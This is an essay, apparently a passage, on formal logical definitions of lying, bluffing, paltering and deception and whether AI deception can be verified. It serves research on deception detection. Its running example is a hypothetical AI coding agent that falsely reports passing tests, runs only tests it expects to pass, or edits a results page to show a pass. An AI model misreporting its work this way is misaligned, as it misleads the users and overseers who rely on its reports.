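# Formal epistemic definitions of AI deception and whether they can be verified

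## What a definition of deception has to capture, and what it means to check one

Most philosophers use "deception" to mean intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Lying is saying something one believes to be false, usually intending the hearer to believe it. Computer scientists have been interested in both since Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a computer tries to persuade a human judge that it is human. Some later standards for messages between software agents assumed that every agent is sincere, which makes them useless for negotiation or electronic commerce, as Sakama, Caminada and Herzig note in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (2014). Today the agents are often language models, programs trained to continue text, which write code and report on their own work to people who cannot check every line.

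Proving that an AI system does not deceive, or building a detector for when it does, requires a definition precise enough to apply. Logicians have been writing such definitions as formulas since the late 1990s, and researchers on causal models and AI safety have added others. They disagree about which facts matter: what the speaker believes, what it intends, what the hearer comes to believe, or what would have happened otherwise. A log file can record some of these facts, but it doesn't record a machine's beliefs and intentions, at least not in a form that people have agreed how to read.

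### The traditional definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying with four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

A lie does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner believes that his comrade is hiding with cousins and tells his guards that the man is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive them about where the man was. Conversely, someone who sincerely reports that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, when it has none, has said something false without lying.

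The hearer also does not have to believe the lie. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, imagines an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who is a skilled carpenter. The carpenter sees through the lie at once but would still say that the agent lied to him. Whether someone has lied depends only on what they say, believe and intend when speaking.

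"Deceive" works differently because it is a success verb. The estate agent tried to deceive the carpenter but failed, so no deception took place. On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Whether someone has deceived therefore depends on the deceiver's mind, the hearer's mind and the facts. If the definition drops the intention, as a dictionary would, anyone who passes on an honest mistake has deceived people. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan accepted that consequence in 1977, but many philosophers since have not.

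A person can deceive without saying anything, as in Immanuel Kant's example of a man who packs a bag as though for a journey in order to catch a thief. A person can also deceive by saying something true. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she was out with him the night before. Philosophers call such a remark a palter. Mary believes what she says but disbelieves the conclusion she wants John to draw, that she hasn't seen Valentino. A formal definition of deception therefore has to require that the speaker disbelieve the proposition the hearer ends up believing, which may not be the one the speaker stated. A program that only compares an agent's statements with its beliefs would catch lies but miss palters.

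| Part | Lying | Deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Required | Not required |
| Speaker's disbelief | In what the speaker says | In what the hearer comes to believe |
| Intention that the hearer believe it | Required, though some philosophers disagree | Required, though some philosophers disagree |
| Hearer's false belief | Not required | Required |
| Causation of that belief by the speaker | Not required | Required |

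Most of the rows are disputed. Thomas Carson, whose 2010 book *Lying and Deception* is one of the fullest treatments of the subject, denies that a liar must intend to deceive. He gives the example of a frightened witness who testifies falsely that he did not see the defendant commit a murder. The witness needs the testimony on record to stay alive, but does not need anyone to believe it. Carson instead defines lying as saying something false, without believing it, in a setting where saying it amounts to vouching for its truth. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Carson also says vouching for a statement normally invites people to believe it, and it is hard to see how the witness can invite a belief he does not intend. That objection seems right, but the witness still seems very much like a liar, even though he does not intend to deceive anyone.

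The role of intention raises another problem. Suppose a crime boss tells a henchman, whom he secretly takes for a police informant, that there are no informants in the organization. He doesn't expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss believes it. Under the traditional definition the boss has not lied, and several philosophers have widened the definition to include this case. A formal language for these definitions must then be able to express beliefs about beliefs.

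Definitions also disagree about how the deceiver must cause the false belief. Suppose Andrew makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on his brain. On one view this isn't deception, because a deceiver has to work by producing evidence, as Andrew would if he wrote a book that purported to prove the existence of vampires and Ben read it. Carson allows for a definition on which any intentional causing is enough. The same reviewer had defended the evidence requirement, but conceded after reading Carson's book that the brain operation should at least be a candidate. Such cases are less exotic for software than for people, because an AI agent that can write to another agent's memory can plant a false record there directly, without a message or an argument.

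Deceiving someone can also mean sustaining a false belief that they would otherwise have given up. Some accounts count destroying or preventing a true belief as deception too, though critics reply that this leaves the victim ignorant rather than mistaken.

Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition counts a statement as a lie if it is false, the speaker believes it is false, the speaker makes it in order to deceive, and the context assures the hearer that it is true. Tests of formal definitions should start with a case that meets all four conditions and then vary one condition at a time.

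### Belief as arrows between possible worlds

Logicians' standard model of belief goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. An agent with incomplete information considers several worlds possible, and it believes whatever is true in all of them. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who are travelling separately to a job interview. Each knows whether he or she will be on time, but not whether the other will. If both are on time, Alice considers two worlds possible, the actual one and one where Bob is late. She is on time in both, so she believes that she is on time. Bob is on time in only one of them, so she has no belief that he is.

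A Kripke model makes this picture exact using a set of possible worlds, a valuation that fixes which basic propositions are true in each world, and a set of arrows between worlds for each agent. An arrow for agent a from world w to world v means that in w, a considers v possible. The formula B_a p, "agent a believes p", is true at w exactly when p is true at every world a's arrows reach from w. Since B_a p is itself true or false at each world, belief operators can be nested. For example, B_b B_a p means that b believes that a believes p, which is the kind of belief the crime boss wanted.

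So far the arrows can run anywhere. Logicians usually impose three principles on belief, and each corresponds to a condition on the arrows:

- Consistency: B_a p → ¬B_a ¬p. An agent that believes p does not also believe its negation. At least one arrow must leave every world, because an agent with no arrows would believe everything, contradictions included.
- Positive introspection: B_a p → B_a B_a p. An agent that believes p believes that it does. If arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, there must be one from u to w.
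- Negative introspection: ¬B_a p → B_a ¬B_a p. An agent that lacks a belief believes that it lacks it. If arrows lead from u to both v and w, there must be one from v to w.

Together with closure under implication, which holds in every Kripke model, these principles make up the system KD45. The system describes an idealized reasoner, because closure means that an agent believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs and every theorem of logic. This is known as the problem of logical omniscience, and Sakama and colleagues acknowledge it but set it aside, as most of the field does. No actual program meets this standard, so a KD45 model of a language model is at best an approximation that works for simple propositions and short chains of inference.

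Knowledge also obeys the principle K_a p → p, meaning that whatever an agent knows is true. Every world must therefore have an arrow back to itself, so an agent can never rule out the world it is in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Hintikka and others treat the failure of this principle for belief as the defining difference between belief and knowledge. A deceived person has ruled out the actual world, and a logic of knowledge cannot describe this. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, uses belief operators for this reason.

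### The running example

Suppose an AI agent a writes software for a user b, who asks it to fix a program and run the test suite. Agent a runs the suite, and tests fail. It then tells b, "The tests passed." Let p be the proposition that the tests passed.

The example needs only two worlds, w0 and w1. p is false in w0, the actual world, and true in w1. Before the message is sent, agent a has seen the results and can tell the worlds apart, so its only arrows run from each world to itself. User b has seen nothing and cannot tell the worlds apart, so b has arrows from each world to both.

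The formula B_a ¬p means that agent a believes the tests failed. It is true at w0 if ¬p is true at every world a considers possible there, which are the worlds a's arrows lead to from w0. The only such arrow leads back to w0, where p is false, so B_a ¬p is true at w0.

At w0, b believes that they passed (B_b p) only if p holds at every world b's arrows reach from there. Those worlds are w0 and w1. Since p fails at w0, ¬B_b p is true. Since ¬p fails at w1, ¬B_b ¬p is also true, so b has no opinion on whether they passed.

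The model also represents what b believes about a. Agent a believes ¬p at w0 and p at w1, so a is right about the tests in both worlds that b considers possible. User b therefore believes that a has the right answer, whatever it is, and so has a reason to take a's word for it.

Suppose b does. Then b's arrows from both worlds lead only to w1. At w0, B_b p is now true, although p is still false. The arrows still satisfy all three principles of belief, but they violate the principle that separates knowledge from belief, because b has no arrow from w0 to itself.

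If a means b to believe the report, the case meets all of Carson's conditions, since people expect work reports to be accurate, and it is a lie on any reasonable definition. If b believes the report because a said so, it is also a deception. If a instead misread the output, so that its only arrow from w0 leads to w1, then B_a p is true and the report is an honest mistake. If a never ran the suite and has arrows from w0 to both worlds, it believes neither p nor ¬p. Van Ditmarsch calls an announcement made in that state a bluff and distinguishes it from a lie. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a paper for researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks, instead describes a liar as someone who makes a false statement without believing it true. By that wording, the agent that skipped the tests and reported a pass has lied.

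The two worlds and their arrows don't represent whether *a* intended anything, or whether *a*'s message caused the change in *b*. Representing these requires additions, such as an intention operator with its own arrows for intention and, for causation, a model that lets us compute what *b* would have believed if *a* had stayed silent.

### What "verified" can mean

Verifying deception in this example may mean using an algorithm to decide whether a formula such as B_a ¬p ∧ ¬B_b p holds in a given model. Computer scientists call this model checking. It is plainly possible for two worlds, since the evaluation above was such an algorithm carried out by hand. According to *Logic Column 19* (2007), attempts to verify concrete systems by proving theorems in epistemic logic attracted little attention, partly because the formalisms were complex, and the idea of using model checking instead gained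 ground after the early 1990s. The amount of computation it takes depends on the logic, and for some of the richer logics this is a serious obstacle.

Another question is whether the model describes the system accurately. The arrows above were stipulated as part of a story, but a real user b may have a browser tab open on the test server, which would make b's arrows wrong. The model may also omit a third world, such as one where the tests passed only because agent a deleted the failing ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that standard epistemic logic assumes the modeller has listed every relevant proposition. If the model is wrong, a model checker will still return a correct answer about that model, with no warning that it doesn't match the system.

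Engineers can settle much of this by ordinary means, such as reading the logs and checking who had access to what. The arrows that stand for a's beliefs are harder to check, as is a's intention, because it is unclear what one would look at. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, identified this difficulty long before language models. Standards bodies had defined the "inform" message by what its sender believes, and Wooldridge observed that this makes honesty a specification like any other, to be verified by showing that the program satisfies the condition whenever it sends the message. But nobody understood how to attribute the beliefs and intentions in those standards to an arbitrary program, so nobody could say whether a program met the standards.

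Wooldridge avoided this problem by using knowledge instead of belief. A program cannot distinguish two states of the whole system if its position in the code and its memory are the same in both. It knows p if p is true in every state it cannot distinguish from the current one. This definition has a definite meaning for any program whose states we can write down. A sender then respects the "inform" message only if it knows the message's content.

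In the running example, the method does not distinguish an honest mistake from a bluff. Only truths can be known, so the agent violates the rule whenever it reports a pass and the tests failed, whatever was going on inside it. Checking whether a's memory excluded a pass does identify the agent that had correctly recorded the failed results. But it does not separate the agent that misread the output from the agent that never looked, since neither agent's memory settles whether the tests passed. Separating them requires a notion of belief, as does describing b once b believes the false report.

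The difficulty is greater with language models, which have no labelled table of beliefs, written by a programmer, that an evaluator could read. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that attributing beliefs to them can be significantly harder than attributing beliefs to people or animals. A change of context easily modifies what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it. Intentions are no easier to attribute. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) separates a model that produces a falsehood because its training made those words likely from one that produces it because of the effect the words will have on someone. Agent a might write "the tests passed" because that sentence often follows a repair in its training text, and the transcript would be the same if it wrote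 the sentence for its effect on the reader.

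## Lying as an event that changes what the hearer believes

When user b accepts the report "The tests passed", b's arrows to the world where the tests failed disappear. Dynamic epistemic logic supplies rules for such changes, treating a message as an operation that turns one Kripke model into another. A definition of lying then consists of a precondition that determines which announcements are lies and a rule for computing the hearer's new arrows. Van Ditmarsch worked out both for one agent lying to another.

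A speaker a who announces p is in one of three positions:

- Truthful: B_a p. The speaker believes p.
- Lying: B_a ¬p. The speaker believes that p is false.
- Bluffing: ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p. The speaker believes neither.

If a's beliefs are consistent, exactly one of these holds. "Truthful" here means sincere, so an agent that misreads the test output and reports a pass makes a truthful announcement that happens to be false. Van Ditmarsch considered a looser definition of a bluff, announcing p without believing it. That would make every lie a bluff, but people commonly think it is worse to say something you believe is false than something you merely don't believe.

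The precondition for lying does not restrict what the hearer believes. It could also require that b considers p possible, or that a believes b does, but speakers often don't know what their hearers already believe. Without such a requirement, the estate agent who misdescribes the parquet to a carpenter correctly counts as lying, even if the carpenter can tell that the description is false.

### The test report as an update

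When speaker a announces p to hearer b, the update rule does not change the speaker's arrows. It deletes each of the hearer's arrows that leads to a world where the speaker does not believe p. The hearer's new arrows are R_b ∩ (S × ⟦B_a p⟧), where R_b is the set of b's old arrows, S is the set of worlds, and ⟦B_a p⟧ is the set of worlds where a believes p. The same rule applies to truths, lies and bluffs, because the hearer takes all of them for sincere announcements.

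In the running example, a believes p only at w1, the world where the tests passed. The announcement therefore deletes b's arrows to w0, the actual world, and keeps those to w1. At w0 the following now hold:

- B_b p. The only world b considers possible is w1, where p is true.
- B_b B_a p. At w1, a's only arrow leads back to w1, so a believes p there. User b therefore believes that a was sincere.
- B_a ¬p. Agent a's arrow from w0 still leads only to w0, so the liar does not come to believe its own lie.
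- B_a B_b p. At w0, b believes p, and w0 is the only world a considers possible. Agent a believes that the lie worked.

The rule only makes b believe that a believes p. User b also comes to believe p because a was right about the tests in both of the worlds b considered possible. If b had also considered a third world, where the tests failed but a had misread the output, the rule would keep b's arrow to that world, since a believes p there. User b would then believe that a was sincere without being sure that the tests passed. The model thus represents b's trust in a's competence by the arrows b has before the message, while b's trust in a's honesty is built into the rule.

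An event model gives the same result and shows more clearly what b gets wrong. It is like a Kripke model, but with possible events instead of possible worlds, and each event has a precondition. Here the events are a truthful announcement, a lie and a bluff. Agent a has an arrow from each event to itself, since it knows which one it is performing. User b's arrows all lead to the truthful announcement, since b believes that a is being truthful whichever event takes place.

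The update pairs each world with every event whose precondition holds there. The example yields two pairs, (w0, lie) and (w1, truth). An agent has an arrow from one pair to another if it had an arrow between the worlds and has one between the events. User b has an arrow from (w0, lie) to (w1, truth) but none from (w0, lie) to itself, because b never considers the event a lie. The deletion rule produced the same arrows.

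The lie needs to be modelled as a separate event from the truthful announcement. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying*, show the problem with using the announced proposition as the actual event's precondition. For the test report, that precondition would be p, which is false at w0, so the event could not occur there and the new model would have no actual world. They solve this by making the actual event's precondition that the speaker believes the opposite, and adding the truthful announcement as the event the hearers think they are witnessing.

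Bluffs fit into the same scheme. Suppose b does not know whether a read the output. There are now four worlds, since the tests passed or failed and a read the output or didn't. Agent a believes p only in the world where the tests passed and a read the output. After the announcement, b considers only that world possible. b's beliefs are the same whether a was sincere, lied or bluffed, so examining b could not reveal which.

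The logic also has axioms for reasoning about lies without drawing models. Write [lie_a p]ψ for "after a lies that p, ψ holds", and [truth_a p]ψ for the truthful counterpart. The main axiom is:

[lie_a p] B_b ψ ↔ (B_a ¬p → B_b [truth_a p] ψ)

After a lie, b believes whatever b already believed would hold after a sincere announcement of the same thing. With this axiom and the other axioms, one can rewrite every formula about announcements as a formula about the beliefs agents had beforehand. Van Ditmarsch uses this rewriting to prove that the axioms are complete, meaning that every valid formula can be derived from them.

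### A liar outside the model

Simpler logics leave the speaker out of the model. In most of *On the Logic of Lying*, the liar is an observer who sees all the worlds and knows which one is actual. Such a speaker cannot be mistaken, so it lies exactly when its announcement is false, and the precondition of a lie becomes ¬p instead of B_a ¬p. Van Ditmarsch compares this speaker to God when it tells the truth and to the devil when it lies, and remarks that the devil cannot bluff because it is never uncertain.

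The standard treatment of public announcements deletes every world where the announcement is false, so a lie would delete the actual world. Even the simpler logic therefore deletes arrows instead, so that the actual world can stay in the model while the hearers stop considering it possible.

"a lies that p" can't be translated as the outside observer lying that a believes p, although the corresponding translation works for truthful announcements and logicians commonly use it. An outside announcement deletes everybody's arrows to the worlds where it is false. In the running example, a does not believe p at w0, so a would lose its arrow to w0, which was the only one it had. With no arrows left, a would believe everything, including its own lie.

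The outside view also gives the wrong result for Sartre's prisoner, because it requires a lie by an outside speaker to be false and the prisoner's statement is accidentally true. If the formal model includes the prisoner, his statement is a lie because he believes the comrade is elsewhere, wherever the comrade actually is. An evaluator who labels an AI model's outputs by comparing them with the facts is in effect using the outside view, and will misclassify every honest mistake as a lie.

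### Hearers who believe, reject or revise

Now suppose that b already believes the tests failed, instead of having no opinion, so that b's only arrow from w0 leads back to w0. The announcement deletes that arrow, and b now believes everything. This hearer is credulous, meaning that it accepts whatever it hears, even if its beliefs become inconsistent. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this with the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which the hero tells his friends that he has only one arm while gesturing with both, and they commiserate.

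A credulous hearer is a problem for definitions of deception. After the lie, B_b p holds and p is false, so a definition that requires only these two conditions would count b as deceived. But b also believes ¬p, so it's hard to say that anyone has persuaded b of anything. The definition must also require b's beliefs to be consistent.

A skeptical hearer rejects whatever contradicts its beliefs. If b already believes that the tests failed and a announces that they passed, b keeps its belief and considers it possible that a was lying, bluffing or honestly mistaken. The event model has six events instead of three, because b may find each kind of announcement believable or not. Agent a knows whether it is lying, but cannot tell from the event alone whether b finds the lie believable.

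*Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation* (Chow, 2020) compares ignoring a message that the hearer recognises as false with accepting its negation. The two reactions are equivalent when there are only two truth values, which makes sense, since a hearer who already believes ¬p learns nothing by adding ¬p.

The third kind of hearer revises its beliefs to fit the new information. The model ranks the worlds that b cannot rule out by how plausible b finds them. User b believes what is true in the most plausible worlds and knows what is true in all of them. Van Ditmarsch's rule treats sincerity as the most plausible explanation of an announcement, followed by a bluff and then a lie. If b thought that the tests had failed but hadn't ruled out a pass, the announcement makes w1 the most plausible world and b comes to believe p. w0 stays in the model at a lower rank, and later evidence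 can raise it again. A user who had watched the tests fail would already have ruled out every world where they passed, and would still believe that they failed.

The same announcement can thus deceive the revising hearer but not the skeptical one, though a has lied to both. Predicting whether an AI system's false report will deceive its reader requires a model of how that reader changes their mind, which inspecting the system will not provide. The revising hearer seems the most realistic of the three, but all of them adopt a belief completely or not at all, and none becomes warier of a speaker it has caught lying.

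### Lies about beliefs, and a lie that becomes true

Agents can also lie about what they or others believe. Suppose agent a never read the test output. If it says "The tests passed", it is bluffing. If it says "I believe the tests passed", the same preconditions make it a liar, because an introspective agent that lacks this belief believes that it lacks it. Yet both sentences delete the same arrows, since believing p and believing that one believes p are equivalent for an introspective agent. Van Ditmarsch prefers to call both bluffs, and shows how to remove the speaker's outer report of its own belief from any announcement before classifying it. This makes the classification consistent, but it is debatable, because a user who reads "I have confirmed that the tests passed" would have good reason to feel lied to.

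Sentences of the form "p, and you don't believe p", which logicians call Moore sentences after the philosopher G. E. Moore, add another complication. Suppose a says to b, "The tests passed and you don't believe it yet." In the running example a believes this is false, so it is a lie. Like the plain report, it makes b believe that the tests passed. But b does not come to believe the whole sentence, because b's new belief makes the second half false, and b can tell. Under a definition in which a lie succeeds only if the hearer then believes the speaker's words, this lie fails, even though b now holds the false belief about the tests that a meant to produce.

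Some lies become true because someone tells them. In van Ditmarsch's example, which is based on an old riddle, someone whispers a natural number to Anne and another to Bill, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne hears 2 and Bill hears 3, so Anne thinks that Bill has 1 or 3, and Bill thinks that Anne has 2 or 4.

If both are honest, Anne begins by saying that she doesn't know Bill's number. This rules out her having 0, because then she would know that Bill has 1. Bill says that he doesn't know her number either. If he had 1, he would now know that she has 2, so Anne concludes that he has 3. She says that she knows his number, so Bill can infer hers.

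Now suppose that Bill lies at his first turn and says, "I know your number." Anne can believe this, because it would be true if he had 1. She concludes that he does and announces that she knows his number, which is an honest mistake. Bill can tell from her announcement that she has 2, because if she had 4, she would have considered only 3 and 5 possible for him and realized that he could not know her number with either. Bill now knows her number, so his lie has become true.

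An investigator who questioned Bill only at the end would find that he believes "I know Anne's number" and that the statement is true. To show that he lied, the investigator needs to know what he believed when he spoke. For an AI system, this means recording its internal state when it sends the message, because its later state may be consistent with a statement that was a lie when sent.

In another version Anne lies first, by saying that she knows Bill's number. Bill has 3, so he knows that Anne has either 2 or 4. She could not know his number with either, so he knows at once that she is lying. Anne could not have predicted this, because if Bill had 1 he would have believed her and concluded that she had 0. If Bill is skeptical, he can still learn something from the failed lie. Anne would have known that the lie could not work if she had 4, so she probably has 2.

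Bill can be certain that Anne is lying and not mistaken because they both know the rules of the game. Without that shared knowledge, a hearer who believes a statement is false can suspect a lie or a mistake, but that suspicion may be wrong.

### Deceiving by lying, by bluffing and by telling the truth

Van Ditmarsch's preconditions classify what the speaker does. Chiaki Sakama's *A Formal Account of Deception* uses the same framework to define deception, which also depends on what the hearer comes to believe. According to *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, by Fowler, Thieme and Licato, Sakama's definition requires the hearer to form a false belief because it takes the speaker to be truthful. Agent a announces a sentence φ, and agent b therefore comes to believe a false sentence ψ, which may differ from φ and which a does not believe. This is deception by lying if a believes ¬φ, by bluffing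 if a believes neither φ nor ¬φ, and by truthful telling if a believes φ.

Lying about the test results is the simplest case, because φ and ψ are both p. Deception by telling the truth is more complex. Suppose a runs only the tests that it expects to pass, they do pass, and it tells b, "Every test I ran passed." User b assumes that a ran the whole suite, so b considers two worlds possible: one where a ran every test and all of them passed, and one where a ran every test and at least one failed. The announcement removes the second world, so b comes to believe that the whole suite passed. This is a palter, like Mary's remark about Valentino's mononucleosis.

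In this example, b had ruled out the actual world, where a ran only part of the suite, before a said anything. Under van Ditmarsch's rule, a truthful speaker can deceive a hearer about facts only if the hearer has already made this kind of mistake. At the actual world a believes what it is saying, so the rule keeps b's arrow to that world if b has one. As long as b considers the actual world possible, b cannot believe anything false about the facts. Detecting a palter therefore requires knowing what the hearer wrongly assumed as well as what the speaker believed.

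No such earlier mistake is needed when the speaker lies. The liar does not believe φ at the actual world, so the rule deletes the arrow to that world. Any hearer who accepts a lie therefore ends up with at least one false belief, that the speaker believes φ. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues quote Augustine, who observed in about AD 395 that a liar whose statement happens to be true deceives his hearer only about what the liar thinks. Sartre's prisoner deceives the guards in this way.

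Sakama's analysis deals mainly with credulous hearers. Fowler and colleagues object that deceiving such hearers is hardly worth studying, because they adopt any belief a speaker tries to give them. Instead, they study hearers who accept only what is consistent with their beliefs, so the deceiver has to plan. In their example, a robot guarding a laboratory tries to send a would-be thief away without a confrontation by saying that it no longer has the key. It must choose a lie that the thief can believe, that supports the conclusion it wants him to draw, and that leads him to leave. If he believes the robot but stays, it has deceived him but its strategy has failed.

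### Misleading by showing

People also deceive through what they do, like Kant's man who packs his bag to catch a thief. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) extends dynamic epistemic logic to such cases by adding propositions of the form o_b p, "b observes that p". A person can observe something without believing it, since someone lost in thought may have a car in view and form no belief about it. A person can also observe something false, because people have illusions. The only constraint is that nobody observes both p and ¬p.

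Their logic has four kinds of action: telling truthfully, telling untruthfully, showing genuinely and showing falsely. Telling works much as before. Showing also changes what the audience observes, so showing events have effects as well as preconditions. A false showing of p requires that p be false and that the performer observe this, and after it the audience observes p.

Icard and Fervari apply this to the French Drop, a trick where a magician pretends to pass a coin from her left hand to her right. At first the audience considers three worlds possible: the coin is in her left hand, her right hand or neither. The magician then falsely shows that it is in her right hand. In every world the audience now considers possible, they observe the coin in her right hand, so they believe that they observe it there. The magician's own beliefs and observations stay the same. When she opens her left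 hand, this genuine showing corrects the audience's belief.

A software agent a can do the same by editing the results page to show a pass. User b reads the page and believes p, but a has not lied because it has asserted nothing.

Icard and Fervari also try to define withholding information. In the verbal case, a withholds p from b if a believes p, b believes ¬p, and it is not the case that b would believe ¬p after a truthfully told b that p. They mean to describe a false belief that persists because a stays silent, but the three conditions can never all hold. Since b considers only worlds without p possible, telling b that p would delete all of b's arrows, and b would then believe everything, including ¬p. The third condition therefore fails whenever the second holds.

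If b's beliefs must stay consistent, as Icard and Fervari require in a related theorem, the third condition is always true. Then a counts as withholding p from everyone who disagrees with a about p, including strangers. The notion they wanted to define seems to involve what a could have said to b and why a didn't say it, and belief updates alone do not express either.

### What the definitions lose without intention

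Van Ditmarsch accepts that lying involves an intention to be believed but deliberately leaves that intention out of the theory. There is a precedent in the standard theory of belief revision, which describes how an agent incorporates new information and ignores what made the information acceptable. Leaving out the intention makes the theory simple and exact. Whether an announcement is a lie depends on one formula about the speaker, and its effect follows from one rule about arrows, so the theory can be applied to a program without deciding what the program wants.

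The price is that some quite different cases look the same:

- Agent a believes that the tests failed and writes "The tests passed" as sample text in a tutorial. The precondition B_a ¬p holds, so this is a lie.
- Carson's frightened witness is lying too, as Carson would agree. But the logic gives him the same description as an ordinary perjurer, who wants the court to believe him.
- The crime boss wants his henchman to think him sincere, not to believe that there are no informants. The logic can express both beliefs, B_b p and B_b B_a p, but not which of them the boss is trying to produce.
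- An agent that says "Every test I ran passed" to mislead b, and one that says it without noticing that b will misunderstand, both make truthful announcements with the same result. Adding what a believes about b's reaction would separate foreseeing the misunderstanding from failing to foresee it. It would not separate wanting it from merely expecting it.

Chow regards this gap as fundamental, because intention distinguishes deception from misinformation, and argues that dynamic epistemic logic as it stands cannot express intention. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest extending the logic by giving each agent a second set of arrows for its preferences, independent of its arrows for belief.

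Icard and Fervari think that their notation already captures intention. The formula [act]ψ is true if ψ holds after the action whenever the action's precondition is met, so it is automatically true when the precondition fails. The formula ⟨act⟩ψ also requires the precondition to be met. They use the second form for the magician and take it to mean that she misdirects the audience intentionally. But a clumsy magician who makes the same gesture by accident also meets the precondition. The formula shows only that she is in a position to perform the action and what follows if she does, so it doesn't establish that she means to mislead anyone.

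The logic also does not represent who acts, so, as van Ditmarsch acknowledges, it cannot distinguish a lie by a from an event that a did not cause and that a and b merely perceive differently. Suppose the test server has a fault and shows b an old passing result while a sees the new failures. If b takes the display as proof that a has seen a pass as well, the arrows change just as they did when a lied. This difference matters for responsibility, because a deceived b by lying but did nothing when the server failed. Van Ditmarsch notes that other logics make agency more explicit by describing what agents can bring about through their own choices.

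## Lying and deceiving as belief plus intention

Van Ditmarsch's rules give the same description to an agent that means to mislead its reader and one that does so by accident. Sakama and colleagues separate the two by adding intention to the logic. Their system, BIC, has three operators:

- B_a σ: agent a believes σ.
- I_a σ: agent a intends σ.
- C_ab σ: agent a communicates σ to agent b.

Each operator has its own arrows. Agent a's intention arrows lead from a world to the worlds that fit what a intends there, and I_a σ is true if σ holds in all of them. In the running example, suppose a wants user b to think the tests passed. At w0, a's belief arrow leads back to w0, where the tests failed, but its intention arrows lead to other worlds where b believes p. The tests may have failed in those worlds too, because a only needs b to think they passed.

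Belief obeys the KD45 principles as before, and no agent can intend or communicate a contradiction. Other axioms connect the operators. An agent has complete and correct beliefs about what it intends and what it communicates. It also intends to communicate whatever it communicates, and intends not to communicate whatever it leaves out. This last axiom seems too strong, since an agent that forgot to mention a skipped test would count as having intended not to mention it.

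BIC has no rule for updating the hearer's beliefs. It describes the moment of communication, and whether a is lying at that moment depends only on a's beliefs, intentions and message.

### Lies about the facts and lies about oneself

The definition of a lie is:

LIE_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

Agent a lies to b if a communicates σ, believes that σ is false, and intends b to believe σ. Heidenreich compared several published formulas with the conditions that most philosophers accept, and this was the only formula for lying that met them all.

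Under this formula, an agent that writes "The tests passed" as sample text in a tutorial is no longer lying, because it does not intend anyone to believe the sentence. Carson's frightened witness is not lying either, because he does not intend the court to believe him. Anyone who thinks he is lying has to reject the formula.

Another problem is that Sakama and colleagues let C_ab cover any way of informing someone, with or without words. If packing a bag informs an onlooker that one is about to travel, then Kant's man lies to the thief, even though the traditional definition of lying requires a statement.

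The crime boss who denies that there are informants in his organization, and only wants the henchman to think him sincere, needs a second formula:

LIE^B_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b B_a σ

Sakama and colleagues call this a lie about truthfulness, and under their wider definition, satisfying either formula is enough for lying. They also show that if saying σ communicates that one believes σ, as theorists of speech acts often assume, the boss is telling an ordinary lie about a different sentence, "I believe there are no informants."

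The second formula was added because the boss cannot intend the henchman to believe what the henchman, as an informant, knows to be false. BIC does not enforce this. None of its axioms connects what an agent intends with what it considers possible, so the boss could intend to convince the henchman while being certain that he will fail. Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, hold that agents can intend only outcomes they believe to be under their control. Adding this condition to BIC as an axiom would rule out such intentions.

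If a tells b one lie along with any number of sincere statements that it wants b to believe, it is also lying about the conjunction of all of them. But an agent can lie about a conjunction without lying about every part of it. A job applicant who claims to be skilled in typing and technical writing, but can only type, lies about the pair without lying about typing. Showing that an AI agent's report as a whole is a lie therefore does not show which sentence is the lie.

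### Bluffs, silence and half-truths

Sakama and colleagues call a bluff "bullshit", after an essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt:

BS_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ

Van Ditmarsch gives these conditions for a bluff. Frankfurt distinguishes bluffing from bullshitting, because someone who bluffs usually wants to convey something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is false.

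The formula doesn't require intention. A financial consultant who charges by the hour may advise clients to buy stocks without having a view on whether they should, and may only want them to think the advice rests on expertise. A salesperson on commission who praises an unfamiliar product does want the customer to believe the praise. Adding I_a B_b σ to the formula gives an intentional bluff, which covers the salesperson but not the consultant.

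Several bluffs can together make a lie. Suppose agent a sees from a summary line that one of two tests failed, but not which one. It reports "Test 1 passed" and "Test 2 passed", and intends agent b to believe both. Each report is a bluff, because agent a has no belief about whether that particular test passed. But agent a believes that the conjunction is false, so it is lying about the conjunction. A detector that checks one sentence at a time would classify both reports as bluffs and miss the lie.

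An agent can also mislead by staying silent, which Sakama and colleagues call withholding information:

WI_ab(σ) = ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ

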